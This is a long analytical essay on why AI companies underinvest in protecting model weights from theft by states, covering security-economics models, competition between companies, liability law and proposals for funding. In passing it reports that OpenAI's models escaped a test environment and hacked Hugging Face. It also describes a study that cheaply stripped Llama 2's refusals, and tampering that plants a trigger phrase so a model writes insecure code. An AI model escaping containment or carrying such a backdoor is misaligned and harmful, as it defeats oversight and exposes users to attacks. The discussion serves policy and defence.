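Gordon and Loeb fixed the probability of an attack and let the company change only its vulnerability. A real thief looks at the defences before deciding how hard to try, and Ebel and Mitra added such a thief to the model. Their attacker gains G from a successful theft, pays c for each attempt and makes as many attempts as the expected gain justifies. The company anticipates this when it decides how much to spend on security.

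As the company improves a weak system, the attacker at first tries harder, because a single attempt is no longer likely to succeed. With further improvement, the attacker cuts back and eventually gives up. The attacker gives up when the chance of success per attempt falls to 1 − e^(−c/G), where c is the cost of an attempt and G is the value of the prize to the attacker. This is close to c ÷ G when an attempt is cheap compared with the prize. If a stolen model is worth $10 billion to the attacker and each attempt costs $100 million, the company must reduce the chance of success per attempt to about 1%. If each attempt costs $10 million, the company must reduce it to about 0.1%.

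The company's best budget no longer rises smoothly. Depending on its starting vulnerability and the model's other inputs, it should pay for full deterrence, spend a moderate amount or spend nothing. In one of Ebel and Mitra's examples, the company's loss and the attacker's gain are both $100,000, and an attempt costs the attacker $10,000. The company pays for full deterrence until its starting vulnerability reaches about 80%, and spends nothing above that level. Ebel and Mitra also find that Gordon and Loeb's model generally recommends too little spending, and that a company may reasonably spend up to nearly its entire potential loss, so the 37% ceiling does not hold.

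Some of this supports the sceptics. A company that can afford to deter a thief completely may do so in its own interest, and another dollar of protection then saves nobody anything. If the company spends a moderate amount, it stops where another dollar would save it one dollar. That dollar would save everyone combined, including the company, one dollar multiplied by the ratio of total to private loss. If the company spends nothing, the first dollar would save less than that. The ratio is therefore a reliable guide to the value of another dollar only when the company is adjusting its spending in small steps.

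The attacker in Ebel and Mitra's model also wants money and gives up when the expected return no longer covers the cost. An intelligence service that wants an AI system for strategic reasons may value it far above its commercial price. In Ebel and Mitra's model, that means G is larger and deterrence is more expensive, even though the company's own loss has not changed.

### Managers who misjudge the risk

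In the model, the company knows v, L and the effect of its spending. Gordon and Loeb admit that there is no simple way to find the probabilities, and that the loss is especially hard to estimate when it could be huge. Companies have much experience with ordinary breaches, whose average cost IBM put at $4.24 million in 2021, but almost none with the theft of a frontier model.

Managers stop spending on security when they believe another dollar would save the company only a dollar, so their spending depends on how much they think a theft would cost it. At that point, the next dollar saves everyone combined the total loss from a theft divided by the managers' estimate of the company's loss. In the worked example, managers who expect the company to lose $40 billion instead of $10 billion spend $794 million, and the next dollar saves $2.50. Managers who expect it to lose only $2.5 billion spend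 $124 million, and the next dollar saves $40. The saving from the next dollar also doubles if managers think the vulnerability is half its true level.

Managers could plausibly overestimate or underestimate the risk. Gordon and Loeb point out that security vendors and consultants emphasise huge potential losses to sell their products, and a frightening incident at another company could have the same effect. But managers may also take years without a detected theft as evidence of safety, when skilled thieves may have gone unnoticed. A company's chief security officer and its senior management may also disagree about the budget, which Gordon and Loeb did not model. Managers' fear would close the gap in the example only if they overestimated the private loss tenfold.

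Managers can also choose to take harm to outsiders into account. Suppose the company counts each dollar of outside harm as 10 cents of its own. It then acts as if a theft would cost it $19 billion and spends $516 million on security, at which point the next dollar would still save $5.26 overall. Even a modest concern for others therefore closes a good part of the gap, which is relevant to Anthropic because it has a public-benefit purpose. However, this defence of premise 4 is different from the commercial one, and it depends on who runs the company.

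Gordon and Loeb excluded national assets and catastrophic losses from their model because it treats a 1% chance of losing $100 billion as exactly as bad as a certain loss of $1 billion. Most people would pay more than $1 billion to avoid that chance. Risk aversion raises the best level of spending, and a company's managers may be risk-averse when a theft threatens the company's survival. Shareholders who own many other companies have less reason to be, because their risk is spread across those companies. A society can't spread the risk of a catastrophe this way, so the worked example probably understates how much protection would be best for everyone when the harm to people outside the company is catastrophic.

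## Why companies stop short of protection against states

An intelligence service is harder to deter than a criminal, partly because it has far more to spend. Stuxnet, the cyberattack that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant, reportedly cost about $1 billion. In early 2025, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage wrote in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that he expected training a single frontier model to cost more than that soon, if it didn't already. A state could then spend $1 billion on stealing a model and still pay less than it would to train one.

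Ladish thinks the most capable states can break into almost any target but not all of them, because finding a zero-day vulnerability (a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about) costs millions of dollars and each use risks exposing it. A company that is number 400 on a state's list of targets may get by with SL4. The developer of the world's best model will probably be near the top, where it faces methods that careful employees cannot stop. The Israeli company NSO Group, for example, sold governments a tool that took over an iPhone by sending it a message the owner never had to open. The lower level, SL3, should stop groups like Lapsus$, loosely organised hackers who in 2022 got into Nvidia by deceiving people and took 71,000 employees' usernames and passwords.

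Companies also can't buy everything they would need to defend against a state. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) argues that SL5 requires isolated facilities at secure locations and counterintelligence work against infiltrators, and that only a government has the authority to provide them. Governments also hold classified information about who is attacking and how, and AI companies see little of it. Even a company that cared about everyone's losses as much as its own would still need government help.

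### Estimates of time and money

Gekker and colleagues estimate that an AI company could reach SL3 in about one year and SL4 in two to three years through private investment. They expect SL5 to take at least five years and to need active support from national security agencies. They give no calculation for these figures. More than 20 experts helped choose and rank the paper's priorities, but individual authors wrote the sections, so the estimates aren't the result of a survey. Three of the authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI companies and could gain business from the recommendations. The paper discloses this, and RAND asked its independent reviewers to look for bias.

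Ladish also cited five years in early 2024, reading RAND as suggesting that some of the research for SL5 might take that long. The two estimates don't cover exactly the same work, but together they suggest that SL5 got little closer in two years.

Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, described a faster plan. She co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry who want American AI companies to have the option of SL5 by mid-2028. That date is a goal, and a company that has the option may still decline it. Thiergart also listed unsolved problems, including whether a company at SL5 could still run its models for customers at all. If it couldn't, a commercial developer would have to choose between SL5 and its revenue.

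Companies were also starting from a low level. Belfield (2024) wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that none of them met SL3. In May 2025 Thiergart guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that the most advanced might have started on SL4.

The only figure for the cost of SL5 is still Ladish's rough guess of a third of an AI company's budget. For a company that spends $30 billion a year, that would be $10 billion a year. Spending that much to cut the yearly chance of theft from 20% to 2% would pay for itself only if a theft cost the company more than about $56 billion. A share of the budget may also be the wrong measure, because much of the burden of SL5 is slower research.

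### The cost in speed

Brundage thinks that security burdens an AI company more by hindering its research than by requiring spending on staff, hardware and software. If fewer employees can use the weights, fewer can help to improve the model. If the company divides its research into compartments, fewer people look at each problem, and mistakes last longer. Researchers have to wait for permission to run an experiment or install a tool. Much safety research requires wide access to the newest models, so some of the lost work would have made models safer. Even a company with no interest in profit therefore has a reason to hesitate.

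The methods governments use to protect military secrets suit AI companies poorly. Many of the companies' most important researchers aren't American citizens, and Thiergart considers the US security clearance process too slow for the industry. She expects that keeping information in strict compartments, as secret government programmes typically do, would bring "prohibitive productivity costs", and doubts that engineers would agree to live beside a data centre in the desert. Researchers who dislike the restrictions can also join a nearby competitor.

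Small delays matter because the leading companies are close together. If a company three months ahead of its nearest rival adopts security measures that slow its research by 10%, it loses 1.2 months of its lead each year and all of it after two and a half years. If the measures slow research by 50%, the lead is gone in six months. Brundage calls a slowdown of that size untenable for a company, but he thinks most individual measures slow research much less and that companies therefore add them gradually.

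OpenAI has acknowledged that tighter security can slow research. In July 2026, after its models escaped from a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, it introduced strict controls on its infrastructure "at the cost of research velocity", according to a statement quoted in Conger's *Autonomous Threat*. OpenAI was responding to the actions of its own models, but controls against spies would slow researchers in similar ways.

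Former insiders say that companies usually chose speed over security. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that staff had raised concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board since before the end of 2022. Some concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April 2026, wrote that the leaders of AI companies "can't sacrifice velocity for security". OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. Most of the critics are anonymous, and people who resign over a problem may exaggerate it. But in August 2026 OpenAI reportedly moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure, which suggests that there was a lot to fix and that the company will now give up some speed to fix it.

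### Waiting for a rival to go first

A company that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors, which wouldn't happen if they all slowed down equally. Gekker and colleagues warn that competition may discourage security spending for this reason, and Ladish calls it a "tragedy of the commons". The table illustrates the problem with a simple game between two companies, A and B. The profits are invented, and are given in billions of dollars relative to the case where neither company adopts full protection against states.

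| | B stays fast | B adopts full protection |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays fast** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: +3, B: −4 |
| **A adopts full protection** | A: −4, B: +3 | A: +2, B: +2 |

Full protection costs each company $1 billion. If both adopt it, each avoids $3 billion of expected losses from theft and ends up $2 billion better off. If only A adopts it, A avoids just $1 billion, because a thief can still steal an equivalent model from B and use it to compete with A. A also loses $4 billion of business to its faster rival. B gains that business but expects to lose an extra $1 billion to theft, since thieves turn to the easier target.

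Both companies prefer mutual protection to the present situation, but each does better by staying fast whatever the other does. Each would therefore gain by breaking an agreement between them, so they would need a law, or a contract with penalties, to make it hold.

The outcome changes if the slower company loses only $2 billion to its rival. A company then earns $1 billion by breaking the agreement and $2 billion by keeping it, so each is willing to adopt protection if it is confident that the other will. Going first still costs $2 billion if the other doesn't follow. In this case the companies need a credible way to verify each other's security more than they need penalties, and verification is difficult when the security levels leave so much to judgement.

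It is unclear which version is closer to reality. Anthropic delayed training in 2026 without waiting for its competitors, so the cost of going first isn't always prohibitive, at least for a company that also has motives other than profit. But a month's delay costs much less than five years of work towards SL5. The game also leaves out developers who would not join an agreement. If every American company slowed down together, each would still lose ground to Chinese developers, who might even benefit from copying the slower companies' published research.

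### The least secure company

An attacker who wants a frontier model can target any company that has one. Suppose three companies have comparable models and each faces a 20% chance of theft, independently of the others. The chance that a state gets at least one of the models is 49%. If one company cuts its own risk to 2%, the combined risk falls only to 37%. If a second company does the same, it falls to 23%, and if all three do, it falls to 6%.

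So the third company's protection reduces the combined risk by 17 percentage points, while the first company's reduces it by less than 12, though both do the same work at the same cost. The company that goes first does the least for everyone else, and a single company that refuses can leave most of the remaining risk in place. Assuming independence is also generous, because if thieves respond to better defences by concentrating on the weakest company, the first two companies' protection reduces the combined risk even less.

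This argument applies only when the models are comparable. If one company's model is far ahead of all others, a thief can't get an equivalent elsewhere, so protecting it is worthwhile whatever the company's rivals do. Brundage describes gaps of a few months, which suggests that such a lead would be brief, but a few months could matter if the newest model had a dangerous ability that the older ones lacked.

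### Protection that works only when complete

Companies might not profit from protection even if they all adopted it and lost nothing to competitors, contrary to the game's assumption. Defence against a state can require many measures that accomplish little on their own. An isolated network, for example, doesn't help if the attacker has already tampered with the hardware inside it.

Suppose, as in the earlier worked example, that a theft costs the company $10 billion and everyone together $100 billion. The company has already bought the ordinary security that pays for itself, and a 20% chance of theft by a state remains. A further set of measures costs $3 billion and cuts that chance to 2%, but buying only some of them leaves it at 20%.

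| | For the company | For everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without the measures | $2 billion | $20 billion |
| Expected loss with them | $0.2 billion | $2 billion |
| Saving | $1.8 billion | $18 billion |
| Saving minus the $3 billion cost | −$1.2 billion | +$15 billion |

The company declines the measures, although they would be worth six times their cost to everyone combined. It would accept them only if a theft cost it more than about $16.7 billion. In the Gordon–Loeb model, the next dollar spent on security saves everyone combined an amount equal to the ratio of total to private loss. That rule fails here because the next dollar buys no extra protection. A donation of $1 billion towards the measures would leave the company $200 million short of breaking even, so it would still decline. A donation of $1.3 billion would change its decision and save outsiders $16.2 billion.

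In practice, protection probably comes in stages. If the first $500 million cut the chance of theft from 20% to 12%, it would save the company $800 million in expected losses, so the company would pay for that stage. The remaining $2.5 billion would save it only another $1 billion, so it would stop there, even though the remaining protection would save society as a whole $10 billion. The company could accurately say that it spends $500 million on defence against states, but it would still face a 12% chance of theft.

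Partial protection can also be valuable because a measure that cannot stop the best-equipped state may stop several weaker ones, so that fewer people end up with the model. Thiergart thinks companies could make attacks much more expensive long before reaching SL5.

### Thefts that nobody notices

All of these calculations assume that a theft costs the company money. Brundage points out that it may cost the company nothing if the public never finds out, even though users and national security suffer. An intelligence service has good reason to keep a theft secret, and if it uses the model only for its own operations, the company won't face a new competitor or lose customers. A theft that investors don't know about can't lower the share price either.

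Ladish believes that most attacks by states go undetected because most of the targets listed in leaked US National Security Agency records don't appear in any public disclosure. That is good evidence that the public hears of few attacks, but weaker evidence that victims notice few, since some may have noticed and kept quiet. Either way, customers and investors don't learn about the theft. In 2024 Ladish expected that states had already stolen model weights and other important secrets from AI companies, though he thought the models of the time weren't dangerous enough for this to be a catastrophe.

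Poor detection also keeps managers from learning how exposed their company is. If a company has a 20% chance of theft each year and notices only a quarter of thefts, it has an 86% chance of noticing none in three years. A company that detects thefts at the same rate but has only a 2% chance of theft each year has a 98.5% chance of noticing none. Three years without a detected theft are therefore only weak evidence that a company is well protected.

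The cases that have become public mostly involve employees. Mint's *AI national security threat* reports that a jury convicted a former Google engineer in January 2026 of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China, and that in October prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. The OpenAI case remains an allegation; according to the court filing, the engineer was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for an AI venture. Such cases give companies a reason to act because they bring arrests and bad publicity, but a remote intrusion that leaves no physical device gives them much less reason.

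### Chinese competitors and Chinese spies

Sceptics can reply that AI companies have reason to fear China even if they don't worry about national security, because Chinese developers compete with them for customers. The distillation campaigns of 2026 support this. Of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic uncovered, more than 13 million came from MiniMax. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. In a White House memo in April, Michael Kratsios accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns and warned that they let foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

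In September, the NSA, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a joint advisory that named six Chinese companies, including Alibaba. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*, the agencies say that the six have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and that DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the true cost of data obtained in this way. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* quotes the agencies describing distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy.

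American companies responded quickly. Anthropic built systems to detect distillation and tightened its checks on new accounts. Semafor reports that rival companies also began sharing information about distillation attempts. Sharing did not require any company to slow down before the others. So companies can cooperate on security when each of them benefits and gives up little by sharing.

But these defences protect the product that customers use. Identity checks and usage limits on each account don't stop an intelligence service from copying the weights. The agencies also think that the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns, and CyberScoop reports that it tacitly encouraged them without directing them. Distillation is therefore better evidence of how AI companies treat competitors, some of whom have a state's approval, than of how they treat a state's own spies.

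How much a company would lose if a state stole its model depends on what the state did with it. If the state gave the model to a domestic developer, the company could lose customers around the world, but it would lose few sales if the state kept the model for hacking or weapons research. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* makes a similar distinction between commercial and security concerns in the American debate. It found that US officials mainly complained about unfair competition, and argued that national security was the better reason to act.

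Distillation may even weaken a company's commercial reason to guard its weights, because a competitor who can obtain most of a model's abilities by asking it questions has less need to steal the weights. The size of this effect depends on how well distillation works. Transformer notes that nobody knows how much Moonshot's Kimi K3 owes to distillation and how much to its developers' ingenuity. Brundage observed that DeepSeek's R1 still performed worse than OpenAI's best models, even if distillation had helped to build it, and expects some attackers to keep wanting the weights.

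AI companies take state espionage seriously enough to hire people to counter it. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have hired people from American intelligence, and that OpenAI's hires reportedly include former CIA staff. These people know how spies work, but they no longer have the legal powers of the agencies they left.

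### Motive or ability

Even if companies had a stronger motive to protect themselves against states, two American failures suggest that they might not succeed. Ladish describes how China stole many of the designs for the F-35 fighter, although the United States had spent more than $50 billion on the plane's intellectual property alone and badly wanted to keep it secret. Chinese hackers also took 22 million records from the Office of Personnel Management, which held the forms people fill in to get a security clearance. The forms list debts, relationships and foreign contacts, which are useful for blackmail.

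A government bears far more of the national loss from such thefts than a company would. If private incentives were the whole problem, governments would protect their own secrets well, but in these cases they didn't. A sceptic could conclude that AI companies fall short of SL5 because nobody knows how to reach it, and that giving them stronger incentives would achieve little.

The details make this less clear. Ladish says the hackers reached the F-35 designs through the less secure of its many suppliers and used that access to get into others. A small supplier would not have borne most of the harm from losing the plans, so its weak defences also fit the argument about incentives. Similarly, the theft of the personnel records harmed the CIA through files that another agency guarded. The CIA, which had the most to lose, kept its own staff's records in a separate database that the thieves did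 not get. But some of its officers worked abroad disguised as diplomats, and the Chinese government could identify them because they were missing from the stolen records. The United States had to withdraw them.

Weak motive and insufficient ability therefore both played a part in the two cases, but it is unclear how much each contributed. The cases also show that even a careful organisation's security depends on others. An AI company relies on chip makers, cloud providers and developers of free software, most of whom would lose little if someone stole its model.

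The two explanations call for different funding. If companies know how to protect their models from states but don't find it profitable, then liability, regulation or subsidies would help. If they don't know how, a larger security budget would mostly buy more of the measures that states can already defeat, and money would do more good in researching new defences and training people who can build them. In that case, premise 4 could be true because each company already buys every existing defence worth buying, while premise 5 is false because a donor could fund the development of a new one. But the United States government has failed to solve this problem and a philanthropist may fail too, so funders who think companies lack the knowledge should expect a lower chance of success.

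### The case that weights can be defended

Brundage thinks this pessimism goes too far, at least for weights, because the file is so large and so few people need to read it directly. A company could keep the weights inside a data centre whose connections carry only approved kinds of data at a limited rate. At one megabyte per second, a thief who used the whole connection unnoticed would still need 23 days to copy out a two-terabyte file. Brundage would add armed guards, a rule that several people must approve any transfer, and hardware that keeps the weights unreadable to anyone with physical access to the chips.

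He aims to make stealing the weights much more expensive than training the model again, and he offers two precedents. Governments have kept nuclear weapons from thieves while keeping them ready for use. The organisations that vouch for the identity of websites routinely protect secret cryptographic keys that could be worth billions of dollars to a thief, even though billions of people depend on those keys every day.

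Neither precedent fits exactly. A cryptographic key is tiny and used for one fixed operation, so it can stay inside a small purpose-built device, whereas a frontier model has to run across many chips and answer open-ended requests. A model can also be stolen by copying its files, which leaves nothing missing, unlike the theft of a warhead. Brundage also admits that when he wrote, confidential computing, which protects data while a chip is working on it, could not yet handle models of commercial size. He would not try to protect most algorithmic secrets, which spread too easily, and he accepts that loss partly because they are useful only to someone with enough computing power to apply them.

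He also doesn't expect companies to build such a system alone. He wants governments and philanthropists to pay for research on confidential computing, and for free, well-documented designs that let employees use a model without being able to copy it. Many companies could use the results. If shared research halved the price of the $3 billion set of measures in the example, the company would pay $1.5 billion to save $1.8 billion, and would then buy the protection for commercial reasons. The designs would also have to save researchers' time, because cheaper equipment would not be enough if the measures still slowed the company's research.

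## Harms from theft that the company does not pay for

The earlier examples assumed that a theft would cost the company $10 billion and everyone together $100 billion. Nobody has measured the real gap between the company's loss and the total. In *Why Security Comes First*, Brundage expects it to be wide, because the company pays for security but bad security could harm the whole country or the world. To judge whether he is right, a funder needs to know what thieves could do with a stolen model and how much of the damage the law would make the company pay for.

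### Who gets hurt, and how

AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and they watch for customers who try to get round the refusals. Someone who steals the weights escapes this monitoring and can also train the model to stop refusing. Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, tested the effect of removing refusals from Llama 2, a model whose weights Meta had published. They asked 17 people to pose as bioterrorists seeking the 1918 influenza virus and to question both Meta's version and one that other developers had altered to remove its refusals. Meta's version almost always turned down openly malicious requests, while the altered one nearly always tried to help. The alteration cost about $200, compared with an estimated $5 million for the computing used to train the original model.

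The experiment is good evidence that safeguards are easy to remove, from stolen weights as well as published ones. It is weaker evidence of danger. Nobody in the study found all the information needed within the three hours allowed, though one person came very close. No group worked without a model, so the study can't show how much the altered version added to an ordinary web search. But the models of 2026 are far more capable than Llama 2. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, by Yale law professor Ramakrishnan, cites Anthropic's claim that one of its new models had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system. A thief could use such a model to break into computers, and the owners of those computers would bear most of the losses.

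Theft can also take away a country's lead in AI. 80,000 Hours quotes David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, as saying that the United States is only six to nine months ahead of China and that "every month counts". If China stole the best American model, the developer might lose some sales, but the American government would lose a military and diplomatic advantage, and it can't make the developer compensate it for that. The American government will count the whole loss, but part of it is a gain for China, so a donor who cares equally about people everywhere should count only the part that leaves the world as a whole worse off.

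A lead also gives a developer time to be careful. AI Lab Watch, a blog about AI companies' safety practices, argues that if thieves can immediately copy models that greatly speed up AI research, their developer can't put safety first without being overtaken. Suppose a company is six months ahead and finds a dangerous fault that takes four months to fix. It can stop, fix the fault and still be two months ahead. If a rival steals the model on the first day of the pause and keeps working, the company will be four months behind when it resumes, so it has a strong reason to carry on with the fault in place. The company loses business, but everyone else is exposed to the faulty system. *Hot Take* raises the opposite worry, that better security encourages racing by making investment in AI safer. Both effects are plausible, and nobody has shown which is larger.

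Brundage's definition of security also includes protection against tampering. An intruder who can change the weights or the training data could make a model write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears in a request. The model would otherwise work normally, so customers would keep paying for it. The company would lose nothing until someone discovered the change, but its customers could suffer break-ins from the first day. A limit on how fast data can leave the servers, which is one of the best protections against theft, makes the weights hard to copy but doesn't stop an intruder from altering them.

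### What victims could recover in court

Victims can try to make the company pay for all these harms by suing for negligence under American law. A company that carelessly lets an employee steal a dangerous model may owe damages to the people the thief injures. Ramakrishnan explains that products liability, the law on defective goods, doesn't apply to weights stolen from storage because it covers only things that a company has sold or distributed.

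Courts sometimes excuse defendants from paying for harm caused by a criminal, but they often refuse when the criminal stole something dangerous from the defendant and the harm was severe and easy to foresee. In 2008, for instance, a Florida court held that whoever possesses anthrax has a duty to guard it against theft. Model weights have many more harmless uses than anthrax does, so a judge could rule either way on a company whose weights were stolen.

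Even with a favourable judge, victims must prove that the company was careless and that its carelessness caused their injury. When a criminal uses a model through the company's own service, the company's logs can show what happened. Ramakrishnan points out that victims of a cyberattack would find it harder to show that the attacker had used a particular published model. Victims face the same difficulty when a thief runs a stolen copy on their own machines. Courts often relax the rules on proving causation when there is strong evidence of carelessness, but victims who don't know about the theft can't gather that evidence.

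Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of lawsuits also gives developers a reason not to investigate or disclose risks, because plaintiffs can use the findings against them. This could discourage a company from searching thoroughly for past intrusions.

Lawyers disagree about how much fault victims should have to prove. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil argues for strict liability for frontier AI. This rule already applies to blasting with dynamite, where the blaster pays for the damage even after taking every reasonable precaution. Under it, a company would pay for harm from a stolen model even if a state had defeated good security. Under negligence, the company pays only if its security was unreasonably poor, and a jury may not think it unreasonable to lack SL5 when no other company has it. Ramakrishnan replies that a court can find a company negligent for doing something at all, if nobody can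 do it without unreasonable risk. To find a company negligent on that basis after a theft, a jury would have to decide that it should not have built or kept the model.

The effects of these obstacles multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that victims can trace a quarter of the harm to the company, win half of those cases and collect 60% of what the court awards. They would recover 7.5% of their losses. In the earlier example, this would raise the company's private loss from $10 billion to $16.75 billion. The security budget that is best for the company would rise from $347 million to $479 million, still below the $1.31 billion that is best for everyone.

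### Damages stop at the company's assets

A company can't lose more than it has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986), an economic analysis of liability, gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm, and who takes only as much care as if the harm were $30,000. Lawyers call people who can't pay what they owe "judgment proof". In the paper's business example, an electricity company with $100 million builds a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because the company can lose no more than $100 million.

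Ramakrishnan gives figures for an AI developer with $5 billion in assets whose model might cause a $200 billion catastrophe. The developer can choose among three levels of safety measures. The last two columns of the table show the cost of each level plus the expected loss, first for a developer that must pay for harm up to the value of its assets and then for society.

| Safety measures | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Total for the developer | Total for society |
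|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Strict liability leads this developer to choose the basic measures, although the comprehensive ones are by far the best for society. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better when a catastrophe would bankrupt the developer, because a developer that has taken reasonable care owes nothing. That is right if courts require the advanced measures, which cost $50 million with no liability, compared with a total of $60 million for the basic ones. If courts require the comprehensive measures, complying costs $200 million, and the developer does better to stay with the basic ones and risk bankruptcy. On these figures, the developer would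 need assets of at least $30 billion for the comprehensive measures to be its cheapest option under that negligence rule, and at least $37.5 billion under strict liability.

Anthropic passed both thresholds long ago. At the offering price, its owners had about $1.5 trillion to lose, so a $200 billion judgment would hurt them badly. For the richest companies, the limit matters mainly when harms run into the trillions. A smaller developer with an equally dangerous model would reach its limit at a much lower level of harm. Victims also can't count on collecting $1.5 trillion from Anthropic, because its share price would probably collapse if its stolen model had just caused a catastrophe.

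### Proposals to make companies pay

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws that centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think-tank comparison. Mandatory reporting makes a theft harder to hide, so the company may lose the trust of customers and investors, but it doesn't compensate anyone the theft harms.

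In the spring of 2026, Illinois legislators were considering two rival bills. OpenAI backed SB 3444. According to the summary in the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026), a developer that met certain conditions would not be liable for critical harms from a frontier model unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. Poor security is often negligent but not reckless, so the bill could have protected a company from negligence claims by victims of a theft. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill was unlikely to pass. Anthropic backed SB 3261, which would set up a system for reporting catastrophic risks. That bill included the storage of a model among the possible causes of such risks, so it could plausibly have covered theft.

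Opinion in Washington moved towards liability after the summer's incidents with AI agents. Grande (2026) reported on 30 September, in *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, that senators from both parties had called for makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability when the models are misused. A week later a House Democrat proposed making it easier to sue developers (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). By mid-October the Trump administration had embraced liability as a way to enforce AI safety, though Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expected conflict over who would pay.

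All of this was a reaction to models that misbehaved or that customers misused. A law written with those cases in mind might leave unclear whether a developer must also pay for harm caused by a thief. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, which could cover the storage of weights, but would also override state AI laws. Anthropic's draft bill relies on testing, outside evaluation and reporting, and would let a federal judge halt a model that posed certain grave and near-term risks, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Such measures might prevent harm, but they don't make the company pay for victims' losses from a theft.

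Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, compares ordinary lawsuits with two alternatives: immunity for companies that adopt safeguards such as outside audits, and a fund that compensates victims regardless of who was at fault. Immunity could improve security if companies had to meet a demanding standard to earn it. A fund would help victims of a theft that nobody can trace, but it encourages better security only if careless companies pay more into it.

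Gopal and colleagues' proposal fits theft best. If a developer failed to secure its weights against outsiders or its own staff, it would be liable for any resulting catastrophe above a set threshold, no matter who did the damage. It would have to insure against this liability or face severe criminal penalties, and the premium would rise with the model's dangerous abilities. The company would then pay for the risk every year, rather than only after a lawsuit that might never come.

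Companies have little reason to buy so much insurance voluntarily. The person with $30,000 in Shavell's example would spend seven-tenths of the premium on covering losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. Making insurance compulsory solves that problem, but *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that it improves care only when insurers can see how careful the customer is. If they can't, the customer has less reason to be careful than before. An insurer could check whether an AI company has isolated its servers, but it would struggle to judge whether the company as a whole could withstand an attack by a state.

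Another difficulty is that a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for even the whole insurance industry to cover, as Anthropic has warned. Gopal and colleagues would allow a cap on liability, like the one in American law for nuclear accidents. A cap makes insurance easier to sell, but the public again bears the losses above it.

### Four cases where value and danger come apart

Sceptics about funding could accept all this and still argue that the most dangerous models are usually the most valuable, so a company that protects its revenue also protects everyone else. Four cases test this argument.

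A state could secretly copy a model and use it only to break into foreign computer systems. The company may lose nothing unless the theft comes to light, while the owners of those systems could lose a great deal. This case is realistic because intelligence services exist to do this kind of work.

In the second, a developer decides that a model is too dangerous to release. Ramakrishnan notes that Anthropic has already made such a decision, and he imagines a developer that shares its unreleased model with a trusted tester whose staff include a thief. The developer has no sales to lose because the model has no customers, but it may still value the model highly for writing code, speeding up research and building the next model. AI Lab Watch is most worried about theft of models with these uses, and a company would have strong commercial reasons to keep such a model from its rivals. The gap between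 the harm from a theft and the developer's own loss is widest when the model's dangerous ability is of no use to the developer, such as unusual skill at designing pathogens.

In the third case, a company has replaced a model with one that is better and cheaper to run. The old model earns nothing, so the company might neglect its security, but a thief could still do everything with it that they could have done when it was new. Protecting it is unusually cheap because no customer or researcher needs daily access. The company can delete the weights or keep the only copy on a disconnected drive in a vault. A donor would not need to pay for this, and a rule requiring it would cost companies little.

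In the fourth case, the company gives its weights away. Ramakrishnan mentions one commercial motive, which is to sell more of something that people use with the free product. A company that sells computing power, for example, could gain if everyone had free models to run on it. Such a company would profit from spreading weights that others might misuse, so commercial interest doesn't always keep dangerous models out of the wrong hands. Security can't prevent the misuse of weights that are already public, so a donor worried about it would have to work on companies' decisions to publish or on society's defences.

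The first case is therefore the strongest argument for outside funding, and the second supports it for some models. In the third and fourth, value and danger differ, but security spending could achieve little.

### Open models catch up

The fourth case also lets sceptics argue that, if a free model will soon match the stolen one, the theft only brings the danger forward. 80,000 Hours reports that the best Chinese models, most of which are free to download, score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. By this measure, a thief who takes today's best American model would gain about half a year over someone who waits. The harm from the theft is then the harm done in those months, which may be much less than all the harm the model could ever do.

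The lag may be longer for the abilities that matter most, because the 80,000 Hours figure is an average over dozens of tests. Ramakrishnan quotes Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark as saying in April 2026 that open Chinese models would have the hacking abilities of Anthropic's new model within a year and a half. The actual delay could be shorter, but that upper limit is almost three times the average.

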